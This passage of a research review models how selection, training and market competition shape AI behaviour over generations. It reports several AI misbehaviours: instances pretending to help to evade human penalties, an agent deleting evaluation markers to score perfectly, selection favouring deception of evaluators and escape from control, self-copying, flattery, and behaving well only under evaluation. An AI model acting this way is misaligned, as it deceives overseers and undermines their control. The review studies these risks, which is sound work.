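- Payoffs could eventually drift far enough to make either action better regardless of what others do. Otherwise the reasoning has nowhere to start.
- Only a tiny fraction of players revise at the same moment. If many revised together, each might do whatever they expected the others to do.
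- Players have to live with a choice only briefly, or care about later payoffs as much as earlier ones.

If the last assumption fails and payoffs change very slowly, history matters again. Impatient players give more weight to the people they will meet first, most of whom have already chosen. Burdzy and colleagues show that a player then acts as if the share of stag hunters were (k + rX)/(2k + r), where X is the actual share, k is the rate at which players get chances to revise their choice, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If k and r are equal, a population of stag hunters keeps hunting stag until a hare is worth more than 2, and a population of hare hunters keeps hunting hare until it is worth less than 1.

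Changing payoffs can also help players who don't look ahead, though less reliably. A population of stag hunters who choose the best reply would switch once a hare was worth more than 3. If its value starts at 2 and moves up or down by 0.1 each period, there is an even chance that they switch within about 270 periods. But they would then keep hunting hare until its value fell below zero, so risk dominance would not determine what they hunted while the value was between 0 and 3.

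### Payoffs that respond to behaviour

In many games the population changes the payoffs itself, for example by polluting or overfishing. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, combine the replicator equation with an environment that responds to the strategies in use. In one game of this kind, a share x of the population pollutes little, and the quality n of the environment moves towards x at a rate ε:

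dn/dt = ε(x − n)

Suppose that the advantage of polluting little is 1 + 2x − 4n, where x is the share of people who pollute little and n is the quality of the environment. If the environment responds instantly, n equals x and the advantage becomes 1 − 2x, so the population settles at an even mixture. If n is fixed at one half, the advantage is 2x − 1, and the even mixture is unstable because any small majority grows. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on ε, the speed of the environment relative to the population. The even mixture is stable if ε is above 0.5. Below that, the population and the environment cycle indefinitely, because behaviour overshoots before the environment catches up.

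Tilman and colleagues find that cycles require a slow environment and, roughly speaking, that people gain more from following a change in behaviour than from leading it. The effect of the environment's response speed varies across models. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), oscillations also end when resources update fast enough. In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025), the speed mainly affects the size of the early swings and how fast the system converges, and in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) it changes the pace of evolution but not the kind of outcome.

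Most models of this type include a delay, but *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) assumes that the environment depends only on the current share of cooperators. Even without a delay, feedback can create equilibria that the original game lacks. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) calls these "chimera games", in which cooperation is stable although standard analysis of a fixed game rules it out.

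In the two-player version of the model in *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Chen, Wu and Guan, 2025), cooperating costs c, and defection damages the shared environment, which reduces what a defector gains from a cooperator by e. When a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators have an advantage of ex − c over defectors. If e is greater than c, the damage turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game with a tipping point at c/e. With c = 0.1 and e = 0.4, cooperation spreads if more than a quarter of the population cooperates at the start. Starting from 30%, cooperation takes about 38 units of time to reach 99%.

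## How many generations do models of evolving AI systems need?

Several models treat AI systems as an evolving population, in which the systems that attract more use, money or computing power leave more successors. These models are mostly meant to show what selection favours in the end, but their equations also imply how long it takes, from a few generations to more than a million. A generation is a cycle of training and deployment in some models, and a round of users or companies copying one another in others.

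### Lineages that hedge against failure

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao divide AI systems into lineages, such as model families that share weights and training methods. Each lineage has many running instances. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either helps humans, which takes a fraction c of the resources it could have used to copy itself, or uses all its resources to copy itself. A lineage passes on its aligned share f, the proportion of its instances that help.

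With probability p, a generation brings a failure that hits all instances at once. In the simplest version, humans then restore only the instances that helped them, and AI systems cannot restore themselves. A lineage's size is therefore multiplied by something proportional to f in a failure and to 1 − cf otherwise. Its average logarithmic growth per generation is, apart from a constant,

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

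Selection favours a lineage in which a fraction f = p/c of the instances help, where p is the probability of a failure in each generation and c is the fraction of resources that helping uses. If failures hit one generation in 20 and helping uses 10% of resources, half of the instances help in the favoured lineage. Helping uses a small share of the lineage's resources in normal generations and benefits the lineage after a failure.

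Selection among such lineages is slow because their growth rates are so similar. Lo and Zhao prove that the log-odds rule gives a lower limit on the average time a favoured lineage needs to catch up with a more common rival. For the half-aligned lineage in this example, starting 1,000 times rarer than its rival, that gives:

| Rival's aligned share | Advantage per generation | Minimum average wait, in generations |
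|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0167 | 413 |
| 75% | 0.0051 | 1,365 |
| 55% | 0.00025 | 28,000 |

Luck also hides the advantage for many generations. One failure sets the half-aligned lineage back against a fully aligned rival by as much as it gains in 13 normal generations. Its expected lead takes about 95 generations to grow as large as one standard deviation of luck. Over ten generations there is a 60% chance of no failure, and in that case the lineage that never helps humans grows fastest, although the next failure wipes it out.

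An appendix to the paper simulates what happens when humans stop controlling which systems are deployed. It starts with 101 equally common lineages, whose aligned shares run from 0% to 100%. For the first 40 generations, a penalty removes 30% of the copies that self-directed instances would have made, and humans give extra resources to instances they judge helpful. After the penalty and the rewards end, selection favours aligned shares of 48%, 38% and 20% in the three cases simulated. The median time for the population's average to come within 5 percentage points of the favoured share is between 600 and 2,200 generations, depending on the case, which is 150 to 550 years even at four generations a year.

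The wait is so long partly because the eventual winners become rare during the period of control. In the example with p = 0.05 and c = 0.1, if two failures occur during the 40 generations of control, the half-aligned lineage is about 1,900 times rarer than the fully aligned one when control ends. It then needs at least 450 generations on average to become as common.

Over the first 50 generations after control ends, the average aligned share is at least 87% in all three cases. Lo and Zhao conclude that the alignment people observe in this period may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains. In the case that ends at 20%, the aligned share looks safe for a long time before it falls below the one third that their model of human growth requires. The behaviour left behind by control would be a much better forecast for those first 50 generations than the equilibrium, which would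 be a poor one.

The estimate relies on the strong assumptions that no lineage changes its behaviour through training or mutation, every type is present from the start, and the environment stays the same for thousands of generations. The paper presents its thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the failure rate and the other parameters are hard to estimate. Most of the paper also assumes that AI behaviour jumps immediately to the favoured share, which it acknowledges is an approximation. One simulation using that assumption covers 30 human generations, while the adjustment in the appendix took 12 to 45.

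Alignment can erode faster if it brings no advantage. Suppose humans restore helpful and unhelpful instances alike, failures are rare, and helping lowers an instance's fitness by 5%. The ratio of aligned to self-directed instances then falls by 5% per generation, reaching 7.7% of its original value after 50 generations. Lo and Zhao call this rapid, but how soon self-directed instances become common depends on their initial share. If 1 in 1,000 instances is self-directed when control ends, only 1.3% are after 50 generations, and they take about 135 generations to reach half.

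The paper also compares genuine compliance with pretence. In one example, humans penalise instances they judge to be self-directed by 30%, and they misjudge one instance in ten. Growth relative to a self-directed type without a penalty is then 0.873 for instances that really help, 0.850 for pretenders, which give up some growth to look helpful, and 0.730 for openly self-directed instances. Genuine helpers would need 51 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population against openly self-directed instances, but 344 against pretenders. Human control can therefore remove openly self-directed instances long before it removes pretenders.

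### When successors inherit what a system has learned

In all of these examples, behaviour changes only because some lineages outgrow others. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this with two faster processes. In its model, one action succeeds with probability p in each generation and the alternative succeeds otherwise. Instances that chose the successful action leave copies, and the rest leave none. A population grows fastest if a share p of it takes the first action, since a population whose members all took the same action every generation would eventually be wiped out.

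Growth regret is the average logarithmic growth that a population loses per generation by choosing a different share f:

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For example, if p changes from 40% to 60% and the population does not adapt, its regret is 0.081, which means it grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

In what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, a small share q of the population already has the right behaviour when the environment changes, and the rest cannot change theirs. If the rest have regret Δ, the adapted lineage needs about ln(1/q)/Δ generations to become common, by the log-odds rule. With q = 0.001 and Δ = 0.05, that is about 138 generations.

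Under Lamarckian evolution, systems also learn, and their successors inherit what they learned. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between current and best behaviour. Near the optimum, regret is proportional to the square of the gap, so a learning rate of λ = 1/2 cuts regret to about a quarter each generation. Regret falls 64-fold after three generations and 256-fold after four, so a 100-fold reduction takes three or four. The share q hardly matters, because the maladapted majority improves by learning rather than being replaced by a rare lineage.

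In the third process, agent-directed evolution, each system also tries out several variants of itself, and an evaluator keeps the best one before learning begins. Lo and Zhao simulated all three for the change from 40% to 60%. They set q to 1 in 10,000 and the learning rate to 0.1, and let each variant close a random fraction of the gap, up to one half. The average numbers of generations were:

| Regret remaining | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and one variant | With learning and ten variants |
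|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Under selection alone, most of the time is spent making the rare lineage common, and the last tenfold reduction takes only about 15 generations. Trying more variants soon brings little further benefit. Since no variant closes more than half of the gap, reaching 1% takes at least three generations however many variants a system tries.

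Learning can also weaken selection, because the lineages become more alike as the majority improves. In this example, adding inherited learning raises the long-run rate of improvement only if λ is above about 7.8%. Below that, the final approach is slower than under selection alone, although learning still helps when the best type is very rare.

The estimate of 600 to 2,200 generations counts selection alone, so these results change how to read it. Developers also train new models, and Lo and Zhao compare inherited learning to training that moves a system towards the behaviour its objective rewards. If training closes even a tenth of the gap per generation, it can achieve in about 20 generations what would take selection well over 100. However, the value of λ is assumed rather than measured, and the model also assumes that learning moves in the right direction.

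### Fast progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao drop that second assumption in another version of the model, where the evaluator has the wrong target. They prove that a system approaches a wrong target as fast as it would approach the right one, and that trying more variants gets it to that target sooner.

Suppose the best behaviour is 60%, the evaluator rewards 70%, and the system starts at 40%. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one variant per generation, the regret that the evaluator measures falls steadily, reaching 1% of its initial value in about six generations. The true regret falls as behaviour approaches 60%, then rises and settles at 0.023, more than a quarter of its initial value.

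Selection still favours any lineage with the right behaviour, but it acts slowly. If 1 in 10,000 systems has that behaviour, the lineage takes about 400 generations to catch up. Smaller errors do less damage but take longer to correct, about 11,000 generations for a target of 62% instead of 70%.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use.

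Training can also undo good behaviour that a system has already learned. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a learner that counts how often its environment has rewarded completing a task and how often it has rewarded following a rule of conduct, then chooses between the two in proportion to these counts. Developers later put the learner in a test environment that rewards only the task. They find that the number of exposures needed to reverse the earlier learning grows in proportion to how deeply it was learned.

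For example, if 90 of 100 past experiences rewarded the rule, 80 task-only exposures bring the learner to an even split. After 1,000 experiences with the same mix, it takes 800. Violations increase well before that. In the first case, 20 exposures raise their frequency from 10% to 25%. A learner that remembers only its last 50 experiences reaches an even split after about 22 exposures, however long it trained before. These are counts of training experiences, and a developer could fit a great many into a single model generation. Brennan and colleagues also found evidence in small neural networks that memory and the training target both matter, but they do not claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

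### Systems that design their successors

The models discussed so far have a fixed best behaviour for the population to find. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers programs that design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants. The possible designs form an infinite tree, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design.

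In this setting, average fitness may not rise, and it can fall towards zero if each program designs a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that the population concentrates on the highest reachable fitness if fitness is bounded and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. This result holds in the limit, and getting close to it could take any number of generations, because the best design may first appear arbitrarily far down the tree. Harris also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection favours deception along with real capability. Allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task, without human judgment, might reduce this risk.

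### Two thousand generations of imitation

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated cultural evolution with strategies written by real language models. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described strategies in words, under instructions to be either collective-minded or selfish, and then turned them into computer code. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games of 20 rounds each:

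- In the public goods game, players can pay into a fund that is doubled and shared equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if they leave enough of it.

The simulated population had 512 users, each with one model and one of the two attitudes. In every generation each user played four games, compared results with one randomly chosen user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if they had earned more. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance each of changing at random. The researchers ran every setting 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100. In the table, a welfare of 0% is the worst total payoff possible in the game and 100% is the best:

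| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users took over in large groups in all three games. In the collective risk game, 80% of users ended up with selfish GPT strategies. Small groups did better, probably because some of them happened to contain only collective users and earned so much that others copied them.

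Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the mixtures that imitation leads to, but they say it does not show how long a real deployment would take to reach them. A generation in this analysis is one round in which users compare results and may switch. The three language models never change, so thousands of these rounds could in principle pass within a single generation of language models.

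The copying rule determines how many generations a takeover needs. If one setup earns 10 percentage points more of the possible payoff range than another, it goes from 1% to 99% of users in about 184 generations. With a lead of 1 point, it needs about 1,840, nearly the whole simulation. The researchers also tried selection four times weaker and four times stronger, which would change the 184 generations to about 735 and 47. Stronger selection generally left fewer collective users, but large groups did badly in every version. The model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, so real users might switch much less readily.

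### The wait behind the AI-race model

Earlier work applies evolutionary game theory to the companies that build AI. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), companies race through development rounds towards a large prize. Unsafe companies skip precautions to save money and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, meaning it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Companies tend to imitate those that earn more.

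The model's main output is the long-run fraction of time that the population spends with each strategy. To calculate it, Han and colleagues assume that new strategies appear extremely rarely. Each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so at nearly any time, nearly all companies use the same strategy. For every pair of strategies, they calculate the probability that one replaces the other after a single company adopts it. These probabilities determine how often the population switches from one strategy to another, and therefore how much time it spends with each.

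The mutation rate cancels out of these fractions, and Han and colleagues do not specify one. They take the limit of small mutation rates to simplify the calculation. The waiting time, however, is roughly 1 divided by the product of the mutation rate and the newcomer's chance of taking over, so it grows to infinity as the mutation rate approaches zero.

A finite estimate needs a mutation rate that is low enough for the method to work. According to *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010), a population of N is uniform most of the time only if the rate is far below 1/N². The race model has 100 companies, so the rate must be far below 1 in 10,000 per update, where an update means one company comparing itself with another. At 1 in 100,000, the equations give these results for a race of 100 rounds in which unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast:

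| | Setback risk of 60% | Setback risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured in the long run | Unsafe | Safe or conditionally safe |
| Chance that one company with a favoured strategy takes over | 64% | Less than 0.1% |
| Expected wait, starting from the opposite state | About 3,100 updates per company | About 1.3 million updates per company |

If every company reviewed its approach once a month, these waits would be about 260 years and more than 100,000 years.

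The second wait is much longer because a setback risk of 90% turns the race into a coordination game. Safe companies do very well against each other, but a safe company almost always loses the race to an unsafe one, which puts the tipping point at about 14% safe companies. A single always-safe company in an unsafe industry therefore takes over about once in 1,060 attempts. With 200 companies, it would take over about once in 90,000 attempts, consistent with Antal and Scheuring's finding that such chances can shrink exponentially as the population grows.

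Nearly all of this time is spent waiting for a successful newcomer. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe development needs only about 14 updates per company to spread from 1% to 99%. An actual industry probably contains both safe and unsafe companies from the start, so it could change much faster than the table suggests. At a setback risk of 90%, the long-run calculation predicts safety, but if fewer than about 14% of companies are safe at the start, selection makes those companies unsafe too. Policymakers who want to predict the next few years would therefore learn more from the current mix of companies than from the model's long-run frequencies.

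The later papers *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) also use the small-mutation limit and report the average time spent in each uniform state. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models competing private regulators, assumes an infinitesimally small mutation rate and defends evolutionary game theory as a useful first approximation.

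Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, use mutation rates that are not close to zero. They had 338 people play a race game in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development over nine rounds on average, and compared the results with an evolutionary model. A mutation rate of 5% with weak selection fitted the results best. At that rate, almost two thirds of the simulated players pick a strategy at random at least once in 20 updates, so the population doesn't have to wait for a rare mutation.

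The predictions still come from a stationary distribution, which does not depend on how play began, but participants who chose unsafe development in the first round were more likely to choose it later. Participants were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses. The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which were that people would behave differently at maximum setback risks of 60% and 90%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

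## Can an equilibrium predict AI values over a few model generations?

Over five years, an AI developer may apply many thousands of training updates and release a handful of major models, while its customers may reconsider every week which model to use. Selection can act in all three processes, so whether an equilibrium usefully predicts AI values depends on which process is supposed to reach it.

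### Updates, releases and customers

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. One training run can update the model this way hundreds or thousands of times. After models are released, customers choose between them, which changes each model's market share but not the model itself. Eventually the developer replaces a model with a successor.

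Going from 1% to 99% multiplies a behaviour's odds by 9,801, so the number of rounds determines how strong selection must be in each one:

| Process | Rounds | Growth in odds needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in a training run of 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Customers comparing models weekly for five years | 260 | 3.6% |
| Customers comparing models monthly for five years | 60 | 17% |
| A new model every three months for five years | 20 | 58% |
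| A new model every year for five years | 5 | 530% |

These rows describe shares of different things. A training run changes how often one model behaves in a certain way, customers' choices change how many people use each model, and developers change which models exist. A model can go through thousands of updates before it competes with another, so a long training run doesn't bring competition between AI companies any closer to equilibrium.

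### Reinforcement learning as replicator dynamics

Some rules for reinforcement learning do follow the replicator equation. In one of the simplest, a learner chooses an action with probability p and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. It then raises p by δu(1 − p), where δ is a small step size, and shrinks the probabilities of all other actions in proportion. Averaged over everything the learner might choose, the expected change is

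δ × p × (u − average payoff)

This is the replicator equation with probabilities in place of population shares. Börgers and Sarin (1997) prove in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. If one action gives a reward of 0.8, another gives 0.5 and δ is 0.01, the probability of choosing the better action takes about 3,060 trials to rise from 1% to 99%.

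Neural networks usually learn by a different rule, the policy gradient. The network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To follow the replicator equation, each score would have to change at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the average. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the standard policy gradient also multiplies this rate by the action's current probability. With two actions and a constant advantage s, the log-odds then rise at a rate of 2s × x(1 − x) instead of s, where x is the probability of the better action. With s = 0.1, this gives:

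| Starting probability | Time to reach 99%, replicator equation | Time to reach 99%, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92 | 1,080 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 138 | 50,600 |
| 1 in a million | 184 | 5 million |

If a strategy starts out a hundred times rarer, the replicator equation takes 46 more units of time to reach equilibrium. The policy gradient takes 50 to 100 times as long, because the learner hardly changes the probability of an action it almost never takes.

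The same factor makes a learner slow to abandon an action it has learned to favor. Hennes and colleagues had a learner play matching pennies, where it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. The policy-gradient learner was slow to switch to tails, especially when the game included a third action that always lost. A learner using exponential weights, which lack this factor, adapted quickly. Hennes and colleagues then removed the factor from the policy gradient by changing one line of the algorithm.

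Research on language models partly supports comparing training to selection. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that the success rate of each reasoning pattern often stays stable during training, and analyses how training changes which patterns the model chooses. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly activates reasoning that the original model could already do.

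Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this kind of selection in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small language model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the rest. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A and rewarded only correct answers. Alice's share rose from about 50% to almost 100%.

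They also prove that, in a simplified model of this process, the policy gradient favours whichever of two equally good behaviours starts ahead. Suppose two behaviours with a reward of 1 start at 30% and 20%, and a worthless one makes up the other 50%. By the time the worthless one has fallen to 1%, the other two are at about 82% and 17%. Under the replicator equation, they would have kept their ratio of three to two.

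Selection can be weak even over many updates. In a run of 190 steps in *The Imitation Game* (2026), the average reward rose from 0.61 to 0.81. If we treat the reward as the share of successful answers, the odds of success grew by a factor of 2.7, or about 0.5% per step, which is far below a factor of 9,801. However, such runs are getting larger. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that the computing power used for this stage of training grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3.

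### Does training count as evolution?

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) calls the updates within a training run "developmental optimisation". On this view, training resembles the growth of an organism, while evolution acts on whole models, which developers copy, fine-tune, abandon or distil (train a new model on the old one's outputs).

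The mathematics still holds despite this objection, because its "population" is the set of responses that one model might give. But the objection limits what we can conclude from the mathematics about competition between models. Most training also involves little game theory. When the reward for each response is fixed, the replicator equation just leads to the response with the highest reward. The concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy adds something only when rewards depend on what others do, for example when models train against each other.

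Dalla Riva also sets out when the replicator equation, with mutation added, would describe competition between families of models:

- Each model's behaviour stays fixed while it is deployed.
- Its success does not depend on which other models are common.
- Developers are more likely to build on successful models, in proportion to their success.
- Successors inherit their predecessors' behaviour, apart from random changes.
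- The tasks that models face stay roughly the same.

Some departures from these assumptions are harmless. For instance, companies that borrow each other's designs may only reach the same outcome sooner. The serious problems arise when the tasks change rapidly, when success depends strongly on the competition, or when engineers change what they are training for. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets. Even where they hold, the population moves only towards the best behaviour it can reach with the available variation.

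The second condition excludes most games in evolutionary game theory, because their payoffs depend on how common each strategy is. Dropping this condition would allow coordination games, cycles and metastable states, which can involve long waits.

### How many releases fit into five years?

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026. Five years would contain two or three such releases at the average pace of one every two years, or about five at the most recent pace. If we also count smaller upgrades and use Lo and Zhao's assumed cycle of three months to a year, there would be 5 to 20. A realistic estimate for five years is therefore 2 to 20 generations, depending on how much has to change before a model counts as new.

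The number of models is a poor guide to the number of generations. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a public repository, had passed three million models by 2026, most of them variants of a few foundation models. If a thousand companies each fine-tune the same model, they add a thousand models but only one generation, although selection then has more variants to act on.

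A lineage can also change a lot in a few generations without any selection. Gilestro studies models trained on samples of their predecessors' output. If 1 in 1,000 outputs shows a certain behaviour and the successor is trained on 200 of them, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 shows it. In one experiment, an image model went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations of training on its own output. Adding about 10% real data in each generation preserved all thirty. Commercial developers use far larger samples and add data from other sources, so their models should lose common behaviours much more slowly, but very rare ones may still disappear.

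### Forecasting a direction

Selection between releases can be far stronger than gradual changes in market share. Suppose a developer builds ten candidate models, releases the one with the best test score and builds the next ten from it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If successors fully inherit this lead and vary as much as before, five rounds raise the score by 7.7 standard deviations. A trait with a correlation of just 0.1 with the score would rise by about 0.8 standard deviations, even though the developer never selected for it.

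This is a useful forecast for five generations. It requires knowing what developers select for and which other traits tend to accompany it, but it doesn't require an equilibrium. Change can be even faster when learned behaviour is inherited, as in Lo and Zhao's models. The best-known evolutionary arguments about AI values are mostly forecasts of this kind.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. The argument requires only that agents vary, that later agents resemble earlier ones, and that some spread more than others. Hendrycks predicts an end result, an AI landscape dominated by undesirable traits, but the argument is mainly about the direction of selection, not the equilibrium of a particular game.

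Hendrycks recognises that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. Once AIs develop other AIs, several generations could fit into minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. This is possible, but the speed of selection also depends on how long it takes to measure which version does better. If customers take a week to show which of two models they prefer, there can be at most 52 rounds of selection a year, even if an AI can rewrite itself a thousand times an hour. An automated test could be much faster, but then selection would favour whatever that test rewards.

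In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the direction of AI evolution depends on who controls reproduction. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans choose which systems have successors. In "ecosystem" scenarios, human control erodes and selection comes from an open environment. They argue that selfish replication then reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, but they don't say when. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they say that any speculation about the timescale calls for "restrained confidence", and argue for immediate regulation because the possible harm is so great.

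*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that researchers expect any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction to select most strongly for traits that help systems escape that control. Farmers could breed animals for milk or wool without making them harder to control, but selecting AI systems for intelligence may make them better at deceiving the people who select them.

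Maarten Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that selection alone doesn't make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction. He and Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which people can select for obedience. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, so the disagreement is largely about how close we are to that ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, but acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that nobody has defined measurable thresholds for telling the domestication and ecosystem scenarios apart.

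Beren Millidge comes closer to predicting convergence, and to a much more pleasant outcome. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Millidge suggested that a society of many competing AIs may develop cooperative values similar to ours, because groups that cooperate outcompete individuals who don't. The conditions for this include roughly equal power, gains from trade, memory of past behaviour, and ways to detect and punish defectors. Millidge also considers an alternative end state, in which AIs merge into a single mind that nothing can later break up, but gives no timescale for either outcome.

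Some commenters on the talk dispute the convergence itself. One argues that evolution could have given humans quite different drives that worked equally well. Another accepts that AIs might develop trust and coalitions but sees no reason to expect these to extend to humans.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, use three standard games from evolutionary game theory to look for an equilibrium between humans and AI. Hawk-Dove leads to a mixture of strategies, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that humans and AI may change each other's thinking, and the War of Attrition, a contest of endurance, may lead to unequal outcomes. The forecast therefore depends largely on which game is chosen. To turn any of these equilibria into a prediction for the next five years, we would also need to know what counts as a round of the game and how many rounds take place in a year.

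### Starting points and rewritten targets

With 2 to 20 releases, the models that exist now will strongly influence the ones that exist in five years. Training itself often preserves this influence. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes the usual objective, which rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving away from its initial behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of a behaviour equal its starting odds multiplied by

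e^(r/β)

where r is its reward advantage and β is the strength of the penalty. With r = 1 and β = 0.25, the odds grow by a factor of 55. A behaviour that starts at 1% ends at 36%, and one that starts at 10% ends at 86%. Even a training run that converges completely would therefore leave traces of where it began. Real runs also depart from this optimum. In theory, two equally correct ways of reasoning should keep their original ratio, but researchers have observed that training tends to make a model's answers less varied.

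Developers can also change the target between releases. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to apply natural selection outside biology, separates this from selection. If z is a trait and w is the number of successors a model leaves, the average trait changes by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of successors. The term on the left measures selection, meaning that models with more of the trait leave more or fewer successors. The term on the right measures how successors differ from the models they came from.

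Suppose two model families have equal market shares. One flatters users in 40% of conversations and the other in 60%, and the second family's market share grows by 20% relative to the first with each release. After five releases, selection alone has raised the average rate of flattery from 50% to 54%. If both developers retrain their models once to flatter users 10 percentage points less often, they more than reverse that increase.

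AI companies could also retrain their models to flatter more because flattery sells. The market would still set the direction of change, but the change would come from decisions at a few companies and could take a single release. An equilibrium analysis that includes only the growth of one model family relative to another would get the speed badly wrong.

The behaviour a developer wants from its models can change. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It retired much of the detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models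 why the principles matter. Some of the revision is reorganisation, and a new document doesn't show that the models' behaviour has changed. But a September estimate of how long OpenAI's models would take to match the specification would have relied on a version that was replaced the next month.

If the target keeps moving, models may follow it at a distance without ever settling, as populations do in other changing games. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a society may never reach an equilibrium and does not have to, because the equilibrium keeps moving too. They think cooperation lies in how a society chooses between equilibria and revises that choice.

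Part of the reason is that AI systems change the game by taking part in it. In one imagined example, competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match demand that doesn't exist. Each system does what its owner wants, yet tables stand empty while hundreds of people can't get one.

The participants also adapt at different speeds. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change a model in days, while new skills, laws and social norms take weeks, months or years. AI systems may therefore settle into a pattern that suits the current rules, then have to adjust again when institutions respond.

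Equilibria can still be useful despite this argument against forecasting a final state. Trivedi and colleagues warn that the timing and scale of deployment may tip a society into a bad equilibrium that it cannot easily leave. Knowing where the tipping points are can help even if nobody knows when the population would settle. Millidge's advice to align as many AIs as possible follows a similar logic, since the initial mix may determine which coalition wins.

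### Behaviour is not the same as values

A population of models can converge in behaviour without converging in values. Selection acts on what models do when someone evaluates them, so two models that behave the same way under evaluation are equally successful, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Hendrycks similarly argues that appearing useful can help an AI product spread, just as being useful does.

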